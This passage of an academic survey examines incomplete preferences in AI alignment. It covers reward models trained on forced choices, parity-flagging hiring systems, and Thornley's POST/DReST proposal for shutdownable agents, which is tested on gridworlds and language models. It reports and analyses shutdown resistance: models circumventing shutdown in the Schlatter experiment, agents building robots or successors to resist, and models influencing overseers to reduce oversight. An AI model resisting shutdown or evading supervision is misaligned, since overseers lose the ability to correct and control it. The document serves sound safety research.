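Other tests measure how well a single order fits a set of choices, not whether a chooser has a gap or is indifferent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses a lenient standard, under which a model must choose in line with one order at least half the time for every pair, and a strict one that requires 90 per cent. The graduate with random weights and the noisily indifferent chooser both pass the first and fail the second. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then look for the costs that best explain the decision. This helps to separate what a model expects from what it favours, but it also looks for a single set of costs from the start.

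### What forced comparisons teach a system

Developers also use forced choices to train language models. A person picks the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A person who has no preference usually has to pick anyway.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show what a learner makes of such picks. They assume that the person has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next around an average of t. If option X exceeds Y by Δ₁ on the first function and by Δ₂ on the second, she chooses X with a probability of about

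Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where τ measures how much the weight varies. To the learner, this looks like a person with one utility function who makes mistakes. The apparent mistakes are most frequent where the two functions pull in different directions. For the graduate's A and B, Δ₁ is 2 and Δ₂ is −2, so with an average weight of one half she reverses herself half the time. For A+ and A, both differences are 1, and she never does.

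A reward model with a single score for each option would therefore give A and B the same score and place A+ above B. The person never expressed a preference for A+ over B, so the training has filled in her gap. If many people contribute comparisons, an even split could also mean that half firmly prefer A and the other half B.

Benavoli and colleagues connect this to whether an AI assistant stays under human supervision. Their assistant can carry out a new plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then allows the plan or switches the assistant off. If she always chooses the better outcome by her own utility function, the assistant loses nothing by deferring. If she sometimes errs and the assistant is certain what she wants, it does better by deciding for her. In 1,000 simulations, each based on 30 noisy comparisons, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of her utility never deferred.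 So if forced choices make a rational person look error-prone, an assistant of this kind will avoid her supervision without good reason.

Their remedy is to let her say that she can't compare two options, and to learn several utility functions from her answers. In one example, a learner recovered two functions from 100 choices well enough to reproduce them. If the person is rational, deferring is then never dominated. That is weaker than being best, since carrying out the plan at once may be undominated too, and the assistant still needs a rule for such cases. (The paper's separate result about shutdown concerns a different problem, which the next section covers.)

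The paper's claim that present alignment methods are flawed from the start goes further than its theorem. The harm depends on the assistant being certain about the person's utility, and an uncertain assistant may still defer. But the first part of the argument does not depend on how the assistant works, since a learner can't distinguish a pick from a preference if the data don't record the difference.

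### Can an optimizer recognise a hard choice?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that present AI agents can't identify incommensurable options, and calls this the identification problem. Most systems with several goals use one of two methods. A self-driving car's planner typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress and takes the best total, so it ranks every pair of routes. The other method lists the options that no other option beats on every goal. That list includes too much, because preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on it if pleasure counted as a goal. It also includes options that someone is indifferent between.

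A near-even split in a system's probabilities does not reveal a gap either, since it may reflect ignorance or equality. Wang adds that language models can label a choice as hard, but that no study has shown they can distinguish incommensurability from indifference. In Wang's view, no study of choices alone could show this. That claim seems too strong for indifference, because Eliaz and Ok's menus can separate it from a gap if we know what the agent finds acceptable. The claim is more plausible for ignorance, because a hidden ranking can closely imitate a gap.

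Wang describes three harms from systems that can't recognise hard choices. Designers can't align such a system with values that have no exact exchange rate. People may distrust a decision-maker that never finds a choice hard. And a system that learns from choices can't tell whether someone who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona preferred it, chose it arbitrarily or came to prefer it by thinking about it. Wang doesn't claim that every system needs to recognise hard choices. People have long used ordinary software that can't recognise them, and a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

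The proposed remedy is an ensemble of reward models that weigh the goals differently and must all agree. The graduate's u₁ and u₂ would form a minimal ensemble, and the system would report a hard choice wherever they disagree, as they do about A and B.

Wang does not test the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. More seriously, the models will also disagree if their designers merely failed to find the right weights. Wang distinguishes the ensemble, which assumes that several weightings are permissible, from methods that guard against an unknown correct weighting. But the computation may be the same in both cases. Disagreement identifies a real hard choice only if the designers have already settled which weightings are permissible.

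Wang's resolution problem is that even an ensemble that identified hard choices correctly couldn't resolve them as a person can. Sartre's pupil might think about his mother and the war until he preferred one course, and in doing so change what he cares about. An AI system can toss a coin or use a fixed weighting, but Wang argues that no known technology lets it revise its own goals in a comparable way, since even self-modifying systems follow learning rules that people designed.

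Solving this problem may not be desirable. A system that could rewrite its goals in hard cases might do so in ways its designers did not want, and its decisions would be harder to explain. A coin toss is enough to choose between two holidays. Wang sees a stronger case for having the system resolve the choice when a coin toss seems inappropriate and no person is available to decide, particularly if we want to hold the system accountable, but leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

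### Chang's Parity Model

In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, Chang (2025) criticises AI design for allowing only three outputs when two options are compared: choose the first, choose the second, or toss a coin. Her Parity Model adds a fourth, which flags the options as on a par and calls in a person to resolve the hard choice. She proposes that the machine should learn from what the person chooses.

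Her main example is a hiring system. Arun is highly productive but a poor team player, while Bing is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The system compares them on the criteria for the job, flags the choice as hard and sends it to the hiring committee. The committee can respond in two ways, which correspond to what Chang calls committing and drifting.

1. The committee commits to productivity. The system then makes the smallest change to the importance of productivity that puts Arun ahead of Bing, and uses the new setting for later candidates.
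2. The committee drifts, choosing Arun without standing behind productivity. The system records that it chose Arun, but continues to treat such pairs as hard.

A prediction of what the committee would commit to cannot replace the commitment, because on Chang's view the commitment itself creates the reason. If the committee misled the system about having committed, the system would stop flagging some choices that were still hard for the committee.

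Chang also wants systems to work with judgements about value, such as whether someone is a good colleague, rather than with proxies. Amazon's recruitment tool, for example, judged applicants by their resemblance to past hires, most of whom were men, and marked down a CV that mentioned a women's chess club. Chang therefore favours small systems, each built for situations in which the same values matter.

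The philosopher Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options instead of the value of each. One version under consideration gives each criterion an interval of possible weights. Chang's earlier proof that intervals can't represent parity doesn't rule this out, because it concerned the values of options. Intervals of weights work much like a set of utility functions, which can represent her three juices.

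According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang leads the one-year project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, under a Systemic AI Safety grant from UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body. The project uses simplified "toy" models. One part concerns recruitment. In another, the team is prototyping an app in which a language model helps people work out whether a personal choice is hard, which values are at stake and what they might commit to. These descriptions of work under way are not evidence that a system can flag the right cases.

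The committee's commitment may also be harder to record than the example suggests. Chang wants the system to change the importance of productivity while keeping its other rankings fixed. Suppose productivity may have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with teamwork getting the rest. Arun scores 8 on productivity and 4 on teamwork, and Bing scores 4 and 8. To put Arun ahead, the system must raise the lowest permissible weight to just above 0.5. Now suppose it had earlier flagged the choice between Charlie, who scores 6 and 5, and Delicia, who scores 5 and 5.8. Charlie is ahead whenever productivity has a weight above about 0.44, so if the system applies the new minimum to every case, it must also change that earlier verdict and rank Charlie first.

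Chang accepts that the results will depend on the order in which cases arrive, because she thinks human values develop the same way. The committee may therefore treat two similar applicants differently if it makes a commitment after considering the first and before considering the second. An employer may welcome this as learning from experience, but the rejected applicant could reasonably object.

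Wang also objects that Chang does not say which kind of AI she means, or why a machine that chooses for us must find the same choices hard as we do, when we never required this of older software. Chang defines hard choices by the reasons that bear on them, but Wang denies that any present AI responds to reasons. Wang adds that calling in a person defeats the purpose of a system that has to act quickly. Chang concedes that her model would be too slow for some uses, but suggests that AI should perhaps not decide alone in a field full of hard choices.

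She also allows that the mathematics could be useful even if hard choices turn out to be cases of ignorance or vagueness. The system would then only have to flag cases that people should look at, not detect parity. But a committee that is merely ignorant should look for more evidence, and it could not learn this from a flag that marks the choice only as hard.

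## Agents built with gaps so that they accept shutdown

Chang's hiring system leaves some candidates unranked so that people will make the decision. Elliott Thornley, who devised the policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, wants to build gaps into AI systems' preferences so that they accept shutdown. He argues that a system with no preference about how long it runs will not use any resources to stop people from switching it off.

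### Why an agent cares about its shutdown button

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 Thornley proved two results about it, which Benavoli and colleagues restate. First, an agent that prefers its button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. Second, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

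The first result concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, lower the chance that someone presses it, or raise that chance. The proof's main assumptions, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, are that the agent has transitive preferences, prefers a higher chance of a better result, uses backward induction, and cares about results but not about whether it has tampered with the button. If such an agent expects to do better with the button unpressed, it reliably lowers the chance of a press.

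The second result depends on completeness. Suppose a system earns its user £3 if its operators press its shutdown button after one day, and £5 in total if they let it run for two. If it cares only about total earnings, it prefers that they don't press the button. Its designers could make it indifferent by adding a reward worth £2 for an early shutdown. But if a client then offers £1 more for the second day's work, the system prefers to keep running, and if the client offers £1 less, it prefers to stop. A useful system has to care about differences of this size, so it will rarely be indifferent about whether the button is pressed.

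Stuart Armstrong suggested a correction that varies with the circumstances so that shutdown and continued operation always balance. Thornley (2025) objects in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that such an agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will ever shut it down. It has no reason to keep its off switch working, and it makes long-term investments even when a shutdown is about to cut them short.

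### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A trajectory is one possible life of an agent, from its start to its shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). He defines preference purely by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

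The table compares the system with the £2 reward for an early shutdown and a system that satisfies POST.

| Choice | System with complete preferences | System that satisfies POST |
|---|---|---|
| One day, £3, or two days, £5 | indifferent | gap |
| One day, £3, or two days, £6 | prefers two days | gap |
| One day, £3, or two days, £1,000 | prefers two days | gap |
| Two days, £5, or two days, £6 | prefers £6 | prefers £6 |

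The POST system prefers earning £6 over two days to earning £5 over two days, so the extra £1 is an improvement. But it doesn't make the system prefer two days to one, and neither would raising the two-day earnings to £1,000.

This gap is wider than the graduate's, since she chooses the much better legal career, A++, over the musical one. Thornley sees no reason why a gap must have a maximum size, and in Chang's example of your well-being and mine, no improvement can close the gap.

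POST is meant as a third line of defence. Developers will first try to make a system do what people want, and then try to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Thornley thinks both may fail because they depend on complicated human judgements. For example, manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resisting, but satisfying the user so well that she keeps the system running does not. Training for POST depends instead on how long a run lasts, which trainers can easily observe. POST also permits almost any preferences within a given length, so it could keep a system shutdownable even if the system cared only about making paperclips.

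### Neutrality about when shutdown comes

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never gets to choose a length outright. It can't be certain that resisting will work or that allowing shutdown will end its run, so each option gives some chance to every length. The agent is therefore choosing between lotteries over lengths, and Thornley derives its attitude to them in four steps.

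1. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to exactly the same lengths. This follows from POST and three further conditions, one of which is negative dominance, the principle that the graduate violates when she prefers a coin toss to a sure job.
2. An agent that has no preference between several results will not pay to make some of them more likely. Thornley imagines a shop where a wheel decides which flavour of free ice cream you get. If you have no preference between the flavours, you will not bribe the server to bias the wheel.
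3. So the agent never pays to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals, so the agent doesn't resist.

In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can give up one paperclip to make a later shutdown more likely.

| Option | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
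|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately at each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it.

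Step 2 is easy to accept for an agent that is indifferent between the results, but harder to accept for one that has a gap between them. The graduate's two utility functions don't support it. An even chance of A or B is worth 5 to her on both. A lottery with a 10 per cent chance of A− and a 90 per cent chance of B− is worth 3.7 on u₁ and 5.3 on u₂, so she may give up a little to make music more likely. If a set of utility functions represented the paperclip agent's preferences, it would leave Allow and Resist unranked, because some functions would strongly favour long runs and others short ones. The agent might then resist.

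POST therefore doesn't stop an agent from resisting shutdown unless the agent also obeys the rule against costly shifts. Thornley expects training to teach that rule. For example, if the user doesn't mind which of two identical coffees a robot brings, trainers will penalize the robot for bribing the barista to hand over the one on the right. That is plausible for identical coffees, but it is less clear that the lesson would carry over to outcomes separated by a real gap in the agent's preferences.

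An agent can also sometimes resist shutdown without giving anything up. It might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley would guard against such accidents by providing several ways to shut the agent down. A harder case is an agent that takes surviving after it tries to resist as evidence of its own power. It might expect 10 paperclips if it resists and lasts two steps, but only 3 if it allows shutdown and lasts two steps, and Neutrality then doesn't forbid it to resist. Thornley replies that surviving after a token effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort. In his example, that effort raises its chance of lasting two steps from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent.

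### Useful but reckless

An agent also has to be able to give up a little now for more later. Suppose it can earn its user either £1 at the first step or £3 at the second, but not both. The first option is better if shutdown comes after one step, and the second is better if it comes after two, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each possible length of time before shutdown and ignores how likely each length is. Waiting for the £3 scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the £1 scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent waits.

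The agent's designers can decide in advance how much weight it gives each length, so that it plans as if an early shutdown were unlikely. But its actions can't change those weights, which makes it reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn £1 legally, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown before it earns another £100, or steal £2, with a 99 per cent chance of shutdown before it earns the £100. Stealing brings in £1 more at each length, so a neutral agent steals, even though its user's expected gain is £100 from the legal option and £3 from the theft. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about theft.

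Trainers instil the gaps in this agent using choices between runs of definite lengths. After deployment, the gaps determine how it ranks uncertain options. If all its options give some chance to the same run lengths, the agent ranks every pair of them under Neutrality+, so no gaps remain among the options it chooses between.

### Training agents to choose a length at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, were the first to test the idea. They trained simple agents to collect coins in a gridworld, a small maze of squares. In a typical gridworld, shutdown comes after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays it by one. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 without the button, but can reach a coin worth 4 only by pressing it. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, and on the i-th run a coin of value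 c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a counts the earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the largest total value of coins the agent could collect at the length it chose.

Dividing by m means that the coin worth 2 in a short run gives the same reward as the coin worth 4 in a long one. The other factor penalizes repetition. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, repeating the first run's length on the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and his co-authors proved that any policy that maximizes this reward chooses each length half the time and collects as much as possible at either length. They call the scheme DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories".

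They use two measures. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality, as a measure, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0, and an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1.

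The agents in the first test learned to be both useful and neutral, but they trained in only one gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new ones. They compared DReST with an ordinary reward for each coin.

| Training | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
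|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents were more useful in the gridworlds they had trained on, but the DReST agents were more useful in new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to their training gridworlds.

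They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of gridworlds with five possible courses of action. On 1,000 new prompts, the model with ordinary training always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST model did so 436 times. The other 564 times it left the button alone and took the smaller coin, the best available option without pressing. It never chose the three inferior options. In another test, the models could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The ordinary model did this 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a model that had merely learned to choose at random would also influence the overseer about half the time.

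A later version of the report, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, deals with this problem. It describes DReST training for two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about various tasks. The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts of an unfamiliar kind, in which a model could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, as resisting does in the paperclip example.

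| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality on new tasks | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Qwen's probability fell past one half to 0.30, and Llama's started below one half and fell further. A general increase in randomness would have moved both towards one half, so these results are evidence that training on definite lengths carries over to lotteries, as Thornley's argument predicts.

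The models still don't satisfy Neutrality, which requires an agent never to accept a lower score in order to influence shutdown. If Qwen sampled its answers, it would do so in about three cases out of ten. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so left its score unchanged or improved it at every length. Qwen favoured influence when it improved the score and was close to indifferent when it left the score unchanged.

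### Giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different solution. They add a shutdown instruction to the assistance game, in which a machine learns from a person's choices what she wants. They first assume that her preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so that the machine can add the two values. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 100 and finishing a task is worth 150, the machine will evade the instruction. If the value of obedience is raised to 1,000, the machine will still evade the instruction when a task is worth more than that. If shutting down has a high value whatever the person has said, the machine will try to get itself shut down.

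On one view, the value of shutting down must depend on what the person has asked for, and obedience must count infinitely more than the task. The agent would first compare options by whether they obey the instruction, and would consider the task only to break ties. Such an agent can have complete preferences, but it violates continuity, because no gain on the task would make up for even a tiny chance of disobeying.

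An instruction with absolute priority would also cover cases that Neutrality leaves open, such as the factory on top of the button, if the machine recognised them as disobedience. But the machine can rarely be certain that it will obey. If one option carries a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally blocking a shutdown and another a two-in-a-billion chance, the machine must take the first, however much this harms its work. Its designers could have it ignore chances below some threshold, but they would have to decide where to set it.

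The machine also has to learn what counts as evading an instruction. That takes the sort of complicated human judgement that makes Thornley doubt developers can reliably train systems to dislike resisting shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for a machine to learn from preference data that the value of shutting down depends on the instruction.

### Whether the theorems describe the right problem

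Thorstad accepts Thornley's first theorem but questions how much it supports the claim that we could not easily shut down an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything, and its preferences may be different once someone has. For example, when Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but it drops the thing when he asks because it prefers not to eat it if he has asked.

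Thorstad adds a stage in which a person may request a shutdown before the agent acts. The request gives the agent evidence that continuing would be dangerous. An agent that cares about what people want also has a reason not to tamper with its shutdown button after such a request, so it violates the assumption that only results matter. Thorstad argues that anyone who claims shutdown would still be difficult must show that agents will badly misunderstand what people want or care little about it.

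Thornley's proposal is meant for agents whose goals have gone wrong without anyone noticing. He argues that this might happen because developers may reward the wrong behaviour, an agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can yet check what it has learned. Thorstad replies that an agent can fail to do what we want at times without being one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. They disagree mainly about how badly training is likely to fail, and neither the theorem nor the gridworlds can settle that.

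Thorstad also reviews the main experiment on whether current systems resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Instructing them to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Thorstad considers the results weak evidence about catastrophes, since no model faced one. The results are also poor evidence that later, more capable systems would comply.

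His other criticism is that POST makes agents less useful. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. This person ignores that paying keeps him out of jail. Thornley had already discussed a similar case, about paying a shady character $10 to protect a car. Refusing to pay for the same reason is a mistake there, because you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than not pay and have a smashed one. A POST agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences.

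A neutral agent may still get its user less value than it could have. In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. With two possible trajectory lengths and an even split between them, it can lose up to half the value. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. Thornley expects deployed agents to do better, because they will choose between lotteries and will invest for the future as Neutrality+ requires. However, no one has published an experiment that trains agents to satisfy Neutrality+ and measures their overall performance.

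### Whether a trained gap is stable

The small Llama model behaved as if it had a gap. It always took the larger coin when the length was the same, but it split its choices between the two lengths even though the coin in the long run was always worth more, by 1 to 25 in the test prompts. An agent that ranked trajectories by a single utility and chose at random only when they tied could not have split its choices across such different amounts. The model's average neutrality of 0.966 corresponds to choosing one length about 39 per cent of the time and the other 61 per cent. So a trained system can leave options unranked, in Thornley's behavioural sense, and still choose the best option at each length.

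Another explanation fits the same choices. Suppose a system wants the largest possible share of the coins available at whichever length it chooses, which is what the reward scheme encourages. The best short run and the best long run then both score 100 per cent, so the system is indifferent between them. Its ranking would be complete for each set of options, though the value of a run would depend on which others were available. The experiments therefore do not show that a model lacks any underlying ranking, but Thornley's proposal depends only on the behaviour.

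It is also unclear whether the gap would last once the agent could plan ahead. The money pump doesn't force the gap to close, since an agent can avoid the pump by sticking to a plan, and Thornley adds that an engineer needn't care whether philosophers call this irrational. Petersen's proof that an agent's choices can stay open also fits POST better than the graduate's case, because an agent that ranks all runs of the same length and never ranks runs of different lengths has the separate classes of options that the proof assumes. At least one option of each length therefore stays open to it.

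Committing in advance is a more serious problem, as it was for Wentworth and Lorell's pizza-sharers. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, an agent will earn £2 and shut down late. If it lands tails, there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent will shut down early with £2 and a 20 per cent chance that it will shut down late with £5. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. The chance of early shutdown after tails would then be 20 per cent, and the chance of late shutdown 80 per cent.

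| Plan | Average earnings if shutdown is early | Average earnings if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | £2 | £2.50 |
| Build the robot | £2 | £3.33 |

The robot makes a late shutdown more likely to come with £5, so a neutral agent builds it if it costs little enough. But once the coin has landed tails, the same agent would pay nothing to resist, because late shutdown then brings £5 either way. Its ranking of the two courses of action changes when a chance of heads is mixed into both, so it violates the independence axiom. An agent like this is not an expected-utility maximizer even if it ranks every option it meets. Thornley replies that the agent can arrange such resistance only if it can bind itself or another agent in advance, and that doing so uses resources.

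An agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. In a discussion of the experiments, one of the researchers conceded that POST alone doesn't rule this out if creating them would help the agent at every trajectory length. But he argued that exact copies would also be neutral, that building a capable agent without neutrality would be hard, and that an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown won't give anything up to hide what it is building either.

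None of the experiments tested agents that remember their earlier choices, face long sequences of offers or can build successors. Cullen and colleagues plan to try more realistic tasks, such as operating a computer or browsing the web. They also accept that making a capable system reliably neutral might be as hard as giving it the right goals, in which case POST would be a poor safeguard. Thornley expects it to be easier because trainers can see exactly how long each run lasts, and so can reward neutrality accurately.
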